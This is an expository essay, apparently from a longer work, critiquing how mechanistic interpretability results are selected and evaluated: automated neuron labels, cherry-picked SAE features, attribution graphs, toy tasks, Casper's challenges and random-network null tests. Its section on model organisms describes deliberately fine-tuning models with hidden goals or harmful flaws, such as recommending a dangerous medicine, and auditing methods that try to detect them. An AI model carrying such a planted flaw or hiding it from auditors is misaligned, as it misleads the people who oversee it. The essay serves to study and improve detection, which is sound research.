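Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easy to explain, by repeatedly writing a description and then adjusting the direction to fit it better. In one layer, these directions averaged a top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the search rewarded only a high score, this result shows that explainable directions exist but not that the network uses them. Bolukbasi and colleagues had also already found that even random directions can look meaningful.

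### Testing the best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) drew 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6 per cent by the method's own measure.

To look for false alarms, the researchers had another model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron responded. To look for missed cases, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95 per cent valid. On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". Another, whose label described technology words related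 to Linux and robots, responded to part of a sentence about a restraining order.

Huang and colleagues show how such labels could have scored so well. The original score used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five at random. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score can expose this only if one of the five random passages mentions 2001. If a share q of all passages do, the probability is

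1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the error goes unnoticed 99.5 per cent of the time. A test that deliberately includes sentences with "2001" reveals it immediately.

The labels contained some information, since labels that the researchers paired with random neurons scored zero on a combined measure of precision and recall. The test was strict in that it counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had said only that a score of 0.8 meant the label accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. OpenAI's statement may be true of many of these neurons. But people who browse a catalogue of labels will probably take "days of the week" to describe what the neuron does in general, and on that reading the labels were wrong about half the time.

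Among the 300 labels, the original score did not predict which ones were accurate, and its correlation with the combined measure was −0.1. However, all 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful score might not predict much over such a narrow range.

Part of the problem is that the labels are written in ordinary language. More than 30 per cent of them contained "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. A vague label is hard to refute because a reader can interpret it to fit whatever activates the neuron.

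The team also used activation patching to test whether the labels identify neurons that affect the network's answers. For example, GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a set of neurons carries the year, copying their activations from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, including one on capital cities. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. In every task, neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words in the test inputs changed the answers far more often.

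Better models can write better labels, so these figures don't estimate what the same procedure would achieve today. A better labeller wouldn't fix the scoring, though, because a test on five top passages and five random ones would still be insensitive to false alarms. This problem matters more as the number of features grows. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) extended automatic labelling to millions of SAE features and proposed new ways to score the labels. Nobody will read a million lists of examples, so most readers will have only a summary of the scores by which to judge the labels.

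### Which features and prompts reach the paper

Even when labels are accurate, researchers still choose which units to show the reader. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) say openly in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's work on SAEs, that they set out to give "a detailed demonstration of a sparse autoencoder compellingly succeeding". They chose a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the layer they analysed, and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features.

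The paper examines several features in depth to show that at least some features respond to one specific thing, have their own effect on the output, and match no single neuron. It argues separately that the typical feature is interpretable.

Bricken and colleagues also published browsable pages for every feature in 90 dictionaries. A sceptic can therefore pick twenty feature numbers at random and look at them, which figures in a paper never allow. The detailed analysis still covers only one selected dictionary of 4,096 features, called A/1, so a reader who samples only from A/1 learns about that training run and not about SAEs in general.

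The authors looked for a simple number that would show whether an SAE was working, but found none satisfactory. This helps explain why so much of the case for SAEs has rested on looking at features.

About a year and a half later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time, so the unit of selection was now the prompt. The method replaces part of the model with a more interpretable substitute that has 30 million features. It then produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence each other and the answer. The researchers prune the graph, group related features by hand, and check the resulting explanation by intervening in the original model.

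Their introductory example asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if the answer depends on an intermediate step about the state.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". It describes its examples as successes and a biased sample, and says that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. This is far better disclosure than in the literature Casper complained about, because it gives readers a rough success rate. Without that rate, they might reasonably have guessed from the case studies that the method usually works.

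The figure is still hard to use. The authors say the rate is difficult to quantify precisely, and they judged for themselves which results were "satisfying". The figure also covers only prompts they chose to try, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different. An auditor who retries with versions of the same question will probably gain little. Four prompts would give at least one success 68 per cent of the time if each had an independent one-in-four chance, but versions of the same question probably fail for the same reason, such as the substitute model lacking the relevant features.

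When a method can miss features, it is harder to tell how often a model uses a mechanism. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it can choose candidates for the last word before it starts the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or it may have planned but the substitute model had no feature for the word. The experiments show that planning happens, but if every detection was correct, the share of these poems with planning could be anywhere from about half to all of them.

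The researchers took some precautions that make the individual cases more trustworthy. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of intervening, and tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing which cases to study. This order makes it harder to adjust an explanation until it passes the tests. They also rely mainly on changes in the model's answers, because some internal effects agree with the graph by construction.

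Lindsey and colleagues defend case studies on principle. They refer readers to a companion paper for systematic evaluation, but argue that a method, like a microscope, is best judged by the discoveries it leads to. That is a good argument for the method's value to science, but a safety auditor still needs to know how often the method gives a clear result.

### Drawing a fairer sample

Most of these problems have fairly cheap remedies. For the inputs, a researcher can divide the range of activation into bands and draw the same number of passages from each. Twenty passages from each of the three active bands of the France feature would contain about 20, 14 and 4 passages about France. As with the oversampled negations in the circuit example, she has to weight the results, here by the size of each band, to estimate the recall:

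(50 × 0.98 + 250 × 0.70 + 700 × 0.20) / 1,000 = 0.36

A simple average of the shares for the three bands would be 0.63. The individual shares are also worth reporting because they show where the label stops working.

This sample can reveal activations that the label doesn't explain, but it leaves out passages that fit the label when the feature is inactive. Adding random passages on which the feature is inactive barely helps, because fewer than 2 per cent of them are about France. The researcher needs a second sample of passages chosen to fit the label, without checking the feature first. She then counts how many activate the feature. In a random sample of twenty passages about France, she should expect about four to do so.

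She can also write such passages, or have a model do it. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method by Singh and colleagues that generates text to fit a label and compares the unit's average response to that text with its average response to unrelated text. An average can hide a label that is half wrong, like the one for the years 2000 and 2001, so it is better to report the share of fitting passages that activate the unit. The most informative tests are near misses, such as "won't stop" and "please stop" for the label "stop after don't".

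Singh and colleagues also tested their method on artificial units whose meaning they already knew. It recovered the right description 88 per cent of the time, but only about 67 per cent when they limited the collection of text or added a lot of noise. This kind of test measures the error rate of the labelling procedure itself, though real units may have no short description to recover.

The people who judge the passages should not know which ones had the highest activations, as in the survey by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Human judgements are expensive, which is one reason studies use them sparingly. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues note that crowdsourced evaluations typically cover only the highest-activating inputs and give unreliable results. They propose ways to make better evaluations affordable.

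The simplest remedy for hand-picked features is to print random ones beside them, in the same format and with the same number of examples. The author should draw the random feature numbers before looking at any features and keep the dull ones. A row of random neurons or random directions is also worth including, because it shows how much apparent meaning comes from sorting passages by activation strength.

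There are two reasonable ways to draw a random feature, and they can give very different results. Drawing from the list of features gives each one the same chance, while drawing a random passage and then one of the features active on it favours features that are active often. If 90 per cent of an SAE's features were rare and clean, and the other 10 per cent were messy and active fifty times as often, a sample from the list would be 90 per cent clean, but a sample of activations would be only about 15 per cent clean (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 50)). The 90 per cent figure describes the dictionary, and the 15 per cent figure describes what an auditor sees when she reads the features active on a particular text.

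For attribution graphs, the equivalent is a list of prompts that researchers fix before running the method. They would publish every graph, with a verdict from someone who did not draw it. With a hundred prompts, a success rate of 25 per cent would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 17 to 35 per cent. Other groups could use the same list to test whether a new method does better.

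## Choosing easy tasks and small models

A researcher who fixes her prompts in advance cannot later drop the ones that give poor results, but she can still choose a task on which almost every prompt gives good results. Readers find it harder to notice that she selected the task this way than that she picked features by hand.

### Tasks that supply their own hypothesis

Some tasks make it easy to form a hypothesis about what a circuit computes. For example, anyone can write a procedure for completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to": list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. A researcher then knows to look for one part of the network that detects repeated names and another that copies a name to the output. Researchers have no such procedure for judging whether a legal argument is sound or whether a user is lying,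 and an explanation of the network would be far more useful for those tasks.

Casper argued that people need deep learning only for problems they can't easily program, so he expects the serious failures of advanced systems to come from mechanisms that are hard to guess. This goes a little too far, because a network that does something nobody could program may still rely on simple parts, such as an attention head that copies names. But researchers who study only tasks with known algorithms don't learn how well their methods work when the algorithm is unknown.

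Casper said that some results in the papers he criticised could have been "effectively p-hacked", because the papers didn't explain their choice of tasks. P-hacking means running many analyses and reporting the one that passes the test. If a method gives a clean circuit on one task in ten, someone who tries ten unrelated tasks has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and readers who see only that success can't tell the method from one that always works. An experienced researcher who can guess which tasks will suit her method may succeed the first time and have no failures to disclose. Casper had no evidence that anyone had tried and dropped tasks, but he argued that the papers gave readers no way to rule it out.

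### Modular addition

In arithmetic modulo 113, only the remainder after division by 113 counts, so 100 + 50 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (a very small version of the type of network behind modern language models) to add two numbers modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. At first the model only memorised these pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump known as grokking.

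The team then worked out how the network adds. It first converts each number a into a position on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Going once round the circle brings you back to the start, just as adding 113 changes nothing, so adding the angles does the modular addition. The network combines the two positions with the standard identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

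and the matching one for the sine. It then gives every candidate answer c a score proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

A single value of k would not separate the candidate answers well. With k = 14, the correct answer to 100 + 50, which is 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112 and a full turn is 113. The network that the team analysed in most detail used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we add the five waves with equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4.

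Nanda and colleagues found these five frequencies throughout the network. A sum of the five waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the output scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons mostly followed a single frequency. The ablations are the most convincing evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else reduced the network's loss (a measure of its error) by 70 per cent. The final layers read the answer from the neurons along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When the team deleted those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

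This is much stronger evidence than most circuits have. The explanation is a formula that predicts a score for every input and every candidate answer, so it can't be adjusted to fit whatever results turn up. The researchers could also run the network on every possible input. Deleting the part of the output that the formula doesn't cover improves the network, so the formula is unlikely to be missing anything important. The team found broadly the same mechanism with other primes, numbers of layers and amounts of training data.

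Most of these advantages come from the task, which has a finite list of inputs, an exact answer for each, and a well-suited branch of mathematics (Fourier analysis). Still, the mechanism wasn't obvious from the task. Most people would guess that the network adds the numbers and subtracts 113 where necessary, and the researchers described the periodic patterns in the network as surprising. Knowing the task narrowed their search, and Fourier analysis let them interpret the patterns once they had seen them.

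Even closely related tasks are harder to analyze. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis would be challenging for other modular operations because not all of them have analytical algorithms, so it uses summary measures of how wave-like the weights are. Nanda and colleagues called their own work a proof of concept. They pointed out that a single circuit solved their task, that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks.

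### Indirect object identification

OpenAI trained GPT-2 Small to predict ordinary text, so a circuit found in it is better evidence about real language models than one found in a network built to do a single kind of arithmetic. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task called indirect object identification. They explained that they chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". Casper's complaint about unexplained choices is therefore a little unfair to them, although their second reason is the one that worries him.

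"Interpretability in the Wild" used sentences built from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3 per cent of cases.

To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with a refinement of activation patching called path patching. They took one attention head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it into the original run, but only along the direct route to a chosen later part of the network. If the lead dropped, the head was passing useful information along that route. They then asked which heads fed the ones they had just found, and so on back through the network. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

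| Group of heads | Role in the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", find the first one |
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word |
| Induction | Use that copy to find the first "John" by another route |
| S-inhibition | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of "Mary" |
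| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

When the team replaced every head outside the circuit with its average value, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's lead. (This figure depends on the type of ablation, among other settings.)

Wang and colleagues expected that removing all the name mover heads at once would break the model's performance, but the correct name's lead over the other name fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over. A researcher who relied on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

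The backup heads also exposed a weakness in faithfulness as a test. The team compared its circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative heads. The simpler circuit missed the full model's lead by only 0.1, while the team's circuit missed it by 0.46, so the less complete explanation scored better on faithfulness. The team therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. They did when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when the team searched for the sets that would produce the worst results, it found some that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original lead. These sets mixed heads from several groups and usually had no obvious meaning.

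The team also found that the circuit doesn't cover what the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers, contribute after the first one. The model could do the task without any one of these later layers, but it failed when the researchers removed them all together. The circuit also doesn't explain what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend. In a preliminary check of GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, some of the heads that directly influenced the answer didn't attend to either name.

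The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model recognises the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name should confuse it. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When they instead inserted another mention of John, the wrong name, the error rate was 0.4 per cent. The researchers conceded that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, but the control makes it unlikely that the extra sentence alone caused the errors.

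Researchers have since kept using the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it on the same model because the answer is a single word that is easy to score, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit for comparison. These are sensible reasons for one study, but if everyone follows them, the field will learn a lot about one kind of sentence and little about others. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes indirect object identification and arithmetic because researchers have studied them so much. It also includes two question-answering tasks because they have been studied less. It warns that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", meaning that methods improve on those tasks but perhaps not on any others.

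Familiar tasks also stop being useful for testing automated methods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 answer that describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads in the indirect object identification circuit but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. If an AI system investigating GPT-2 Small reports the same heads, it may be repeating published findings from its training data.

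### A much larger model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, answers multiple-choice exam questions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 Small. It has to work out which answer is right and then give its letter, A, B, C or D. Giving the letter turned out to be a separate skill from finding the answer. A version with 7 billion parameters was right 32 per cent of the time when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers, but 26 per cent, close to guessing, when it had to give the letter. The 70-billion-parameter version was right 68 per cent of the time with letters.

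The researchers explained only how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, because this part is algorithmic, like the tasks on which circuit analysis had worked before. They left knowledge retrieval to future work. They also used only six exam topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well. So they moved to a much larger model but openly kept to a favourable task.

The standard methods found the relevant parts of Chinchilla. Of its 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 layers accounted for 80 per cent of the direct positive effect on the score of the correct letter. When the team copied the activations of all 45 from one question into another, they recovered most of the model's performance. Some of the heads were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output.

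It was harder to establish what these heads represent. The team guessed that they encode something like "the second item in a list", and found that three dimensions were enough to describe how each head selects a letter on ordinary questions. The team then changed the labels, because heads that encode list position should work as well with O, E, B and P as with A, B, C and D. With random letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

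The explanation would have looked complete if it had been tested only on ordinary exam questions. Replacing the letters A to D with random letters showed that the heads partly track position and partly depend on the particular letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues called their results promising, but "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". Even on a task chosen for its simplicity, locating the components in a large model was easier than determining what information they carry.

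### A task with no algorithm

The example about Paris in the first section depends on factual recall. Late in 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Nanda published an attempt to explain such recall down to individual neurons. The researchers gave Pythia 2.8B, a medium-sized language model, prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

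They traced the general route fairly easily. Early attention layers combine the parts of the name, and five MLP layers turn the name into a representation of the person. A simple linear calculation can then read off the sport, and later attention heads carry it to the output. But the researchers couldn't explain how the five layers get from a name to a sport. One hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code and the later ones look the code up. If so, the sport should be unreadable until the lookup begins. Instead, it became steadily easier to read through the supposed scrambling layers, so they rejected the strong version of the hypothesis. After six or seven person-months they had essentially given up.

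They also had a plausible explanation for the failure. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett played baseball. A network can memorise unrelated facts like these in any way that fits, so there is no particular reason to expect meaningful intermediate steps. The task has a procedure only in the trivial sense of looking up each name in a list. The team suggested treating the five layers as a closed box and studying how the rest of the model uses their output.

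This was a single attempt on a single kind of fact, and the researchers said they could not rule out success with other techniques. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and traces circuits through the neurons directly. This result may make MLP layers easier to understand than they seemed in 2023. But a short list of neurons that matter for recalling facts about Michael Jordan would not by itself explain how the model stores those facts.

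The DeepMind team deserves credit for publishing a largely negative result, but its reporting was still somewhat selective. The researchers mentioned toy experiments in which small networks memorised random labels for pairs of numbers, which they said were no easier to interpret. According to a reader who corresponded with them, they left out the details because the results were uniformly negative. Those details would have been useful because they bear on whether pure memorisation can be interpreted even under ideal conditions.

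### Puzzles set by a critic

One way to stop researchers from choosing convenient tasks is to have someone else set the task. In February 2023, Casper trained two small networks to sort inputs into two classes, kept the rules secret, and challenged others to work out the rules by studying the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, though their solution to the second came with a qualification.

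The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes by a secret rule. Images very similar or very dissimilar to a particular picture of a 1 belonged to one class, and the rest belonged to the other. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that 48 of the 200 neurons in a late layer detected the picture, 31 detected its negative, and 121 did nothing. A simple rule based on this finding agreed with the network on 96.2 per cent of images.

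They then used causal scrubbing, which replaces each neuron's activation with its activation on another image that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should make no difference. After the swaps, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's labels stayed the same. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. His one regret was publishing the picture of the 1 as a hint, because it let another person find the rule by playing with the network, without any mechanistic interpretability.

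The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 into two classes. Its inputs had the same range as those of the modular addition network, but its rule was an arbitrary mixture of powers, square roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn report in the transformer part of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* that the network never learned this rule. It had memorised the shapes that the two classes make when all the pairs are laid out on a grid, and filled in the gaps. It gave each pair two scores and assigned it to one class only if both scores passed their thresholds. Causal scrubbing preserved about 94 per cent of the network's labels. The scores come from four lists of 114 numbers, so 456 numbers and two thresholds reproduce at least 91.5 per cent of the labels for the 12,769 pairs. This is a real simplification, but it is much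 longer than Casper's rule, which takes a few lines of code.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't think this counted against interpretability. They had set out to learn what the network does, and the original rule would probably not have helped them predict its behaviour. Casper partly agreed and declared the puzzle solved "with an asterisk", but he thought that work on convenient tasks encourages the belief that networks contain neat programs. If many networks interpolate between examples instead, researchers shouldn't expect to find anything like the modular addition formula in them.

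One network is weak evidence for that, even alongside the other support that Casper cites. He was also selecting, but in the opposite direction, because he designed the second puzzle partly to demonstrate how hard it is to recover such a rule. The two puzzles show that the same pair of researchers, who chose neither task, could find a simple mechanism in one network and a compressed table in another. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* analyzes the second network further, so the pair's account may not be final.

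Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also disclosed how much work their solutions took, which papers usually omit. Each solution took two somewhat experienced researchers about 24 working hours, followed by several more days of testing, and their posts skip all the wrong turns. For the transformer, they had tried attention patterns, patching and ablating neurons before they looked in the right place. Readers who see only the polished solution can easily conclude that the method leads straight to the answer.

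### Explanations of toy networks change too

Explanations of how small networks perform modular addition and related tasks have kept changing, even though researchers are supposed to be able to understand such networks completely. Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set that satisfies a few conditions, such as being reversible. Another group operation combines two shuffles of a row of objects by performing one after the other, which amounts to a single shuffle.

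*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) looked for an explanation that would also cover other groups, since the Fourier method is specific to modular addition. It proposed that a network represents each element as a matrix and combines two elements by multiplying their matrices. Rotating a point on a circle is one of the simplest cases, so the explanation by Nanda and colleagues is a special case of this one.

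According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), follow-up work showed that networks can learn modular addition in different ways. Changing the training settings could lead a network to learn a qualitatively different mechanism, and the architecture mattered too. One-layer transformers used a handful of frequencies, while simpler networks without attention used about half as many as there are numbers to add, which would be 56 for arithmetic modulo 113. Researchers found no similarities across different groups. The 2025 paper proposes a single abstract algorithm behind this variety, at least for modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still treats it as an open question how two-layer networks use their Fourier features to carry out the algorithm precisely, and offers its own answer.

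This doesn't refute Nanda and colleagues, whose evidence concerned their own networks, but it does count against assuming that a fully explained network is representative of others trained on the same task. If a change of architecture can alter the mechanism for adding two numbers, we shouldn't assume without checking that a mechanism found in a toy network carries over to a large language model.

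### Model organisms

Researchers who want to test whether a method can find dangerous behaviour have few confirmed cases to use, so many make their own. They deliberately train a model to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, and check whether the method finds it. Such a model is called a model organism. Its flaws resemble the ones that matter for safety, but the way researchers train them in may make them unusually easy to find, so these tests may still have the streetlight problem.

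Researchers usually plant a flaw in a model by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples of the flaw. The difficulty is that this training may leave easily readable traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that running the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning, then subtracting one set of activations from the other, can reveal a good deal about what the fine-tuning was for.

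Suppose a team trains a model to recommend a dangerous medicine, using only a few thousand conversations about that medicine. An auditor who compares the model before and after this training may find signs of the medicine everywhere. She has detected intensive training on one subject, which is easier than detecting a flaw. An accidental flaw would probably come from a small part of a long and varied training process, mixed with thousands of harmless changes, and there might be no clean earlier version to compare. Auditing games, in which teams try to find a planted flaw, have the same weakness if the flawed model is unrealistic.

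A control would help to show whether the method detects the harmful flaw or only narrow training. The team could train a second model just as narrowly on something harmless, such as conversations about gardening. If the method flags both models in the same way, it detects narrow training. The team could also mix the harmful examples into increasing amounts of ordinary text and record how quickly the method's success rate falls. A method that still works when one training example in a thousand is harmful is much more credible than one that works only when all of them are.

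### The case for starting small

The best reason for working with simple systems is that someone knows the right answer, so researchers can check their explanations against it. The solvers of Casper's first puzzle could ask him whether their rule was correct, but researchers studying a commercial language model have no one to ask.

Simple systems also let researchers discover with little effort that a method doesn't work. A reader who replied to Casper argued that toy problems are accessible to more people, take fewer resources to repeat, and let researchers study one difficulty at a time, and that researchers can always discard the solutions that don't scale. New methods may perform too poorly at first to justify an expensive trial on a large model. If a method can't explain a one-layer network whose mechanism its users already know, they have little reason to trust it on a model with eighty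 layers. A few methods may work properly only on large models, but their supporters should have to explain why.

A failure on a toy task is more informative than a success. DeepMind's researchers couldn't interpret small networks that had memorised random labels, even though they knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked. This gave them a reason to doubt that the facts stored in a larger model, such as Pythia, would be easier to interpret. A success would have been much weaker evidence about Pythia, because the conditions of the toy task were ideal.

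Toy systems are also good for training researchers. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offer a small network each month, except during the summer break, for anyone to reverse-engineer. The networks perform tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence. Reverse-engineering them is useful practice even if frontier models count symbols differently.

Wang and colleagues made a more ambitious argument by comparing their work to biology, where close study of one species leads to discoveries about others. Some evidence supports them, since the patching methods that worked on GPT-2 Small also worked on Chinchilla. When Lieberum and colleagues got confusing results from patching single components in Chinchilla, they suspected the kind of backup behaviour that Wang's team had found. Knowledge of what can go wrong in an experiment seems to have carried over better than knowledge of particular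 mechanisms. But the comparison has a limit, because mice and humans share ancestors, which gives biologists a reason to expect shared mechanisms. Researchers have to establish any such similarity between two networks by experiment.

### From a toy result to a claim about large models

A claim about large models needs evidence that they share the conditions that made the toy result possible. The modular addition network's clean formula emerged only after training continued long past the point of memorisation, with a penalty on large weights that gradually removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues found that without this penalty or something similar, their networks didn't make the jump from memorisation to the formula. A language model, however, has to keep a vast number of memorised facts to do its job. Anyone who infers from modular addition that language models also settle into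 clean algorithms has to show that something removes memorised answers there too, at least for the behaviour in question.

The toy result should also yield a prediction that could fail in the larger model. "Large models contain interpretable circuits" is too vague, because a determined researcher will find something that fits. A useful prediction would be, for example, that heads in a named model copy the remaining name, that repeating that name will raise the error rate, and that other heads will take over if those heads are removed. Wang and colleagues took a first step of this kind when they examined GPT-2 Medium, and their mixed result is more informative about scaling than another success on GPT-2 Small would have been.

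Removing the conveniences one at a time helps researchers find out which change makes a method fail. The methods for locating components still worked when the model grew from GPT-2 Small to Chinchilla and the task stayed algorithmic. Replacing A, B, C and D with random letters changed only the labels, but the explanation lost about half or more of its success. Switching from names to athletes removed the algorithm, and the attempt to explain the mechanism failed. If researchers had gone directly from modular addition to detecting lies in a large model and failed, they would not have known which of the many differences caused the failure.

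Studies should also report human effort, because it may be the first resource to run short as models grow. Two people took about 24 hours to explain a one-layer transformer, and a team of specialists spent more than half a person-year on three sports without finishing. These tasks differ too much to establish a trend. But if a toy study doesn't report how many hours it took, readers can't tell whether its method would be practical on a model with thousands of heads.

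## When the explanation depends on the analysis

Even if a researcher draws her features at random, fixes her prompts in advance and studies a realistic task, her explanation can reflect her method more than the network. She can check for this by running the same analysis on a network that can't contain the proposed mechanism, or by rerunning it on the real network with other reasonable settings.

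### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs, a result people might have believed if the subject had been alive. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested them without correcting for the number of tests.

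A network with random weights can serve the same purpose as the salmon. It has the architecture of the trained network but has learned nothing, so any learned mechanism that an analysis finds in it is an artefact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects such artefacts from earlier work. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's decision, can still look plausible when the network's weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs find apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers.

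The paper also includes its own small demonstration, which ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomised BERT and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether a sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, as a few will by chance when many are tested. Correcting for multiple tests should remove them.

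That correction doesn't help when a method also does much better than chance on random networks. A random network consistently turns different texts into different activations, so much of the information in the text survives. A method that finds this information will do much better than chance, even though the network learned none of it. The method's results on a trained network should therefore be compared with its results on a random network, not with chance. If an SAE also finds plausible features in a random network, plausibility alone can't distinguish them from a trained network's features, though the trained network's features may still be meaningful.

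### Testing against the null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. The researcher chooses a score for how well an explanation fits. For example, she might use the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that she trains to read some property, such as sentiment, from the activations. She computes the score for the trained network, then repeats the whole analysis on B random versions of it. The p-value is

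p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If three out of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. The added 1s count the trained network as a member of the group. If it were no different from the others, each of the 101 networks would be equally likely to come first, so the trained one would reach a p-value of 1/101 only about 1 per cent of the time. That is the lowest p-value possible with 100 random networks. At least 20 are needed to get below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

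The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes used BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks. A likely reason is that a review containing "terrible" is usually negative, and even a random network gives "terrible" its own activations, which the probe can learn to recognise. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its later layers did increasingly well compared with the random networks, and a larger sample might have shown a significant difference.

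The second task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and the gap was much smaller than the gap between BERT and a simple guess. The other layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the words themselves, so finding it in those layers isn't evidence that they computed it.

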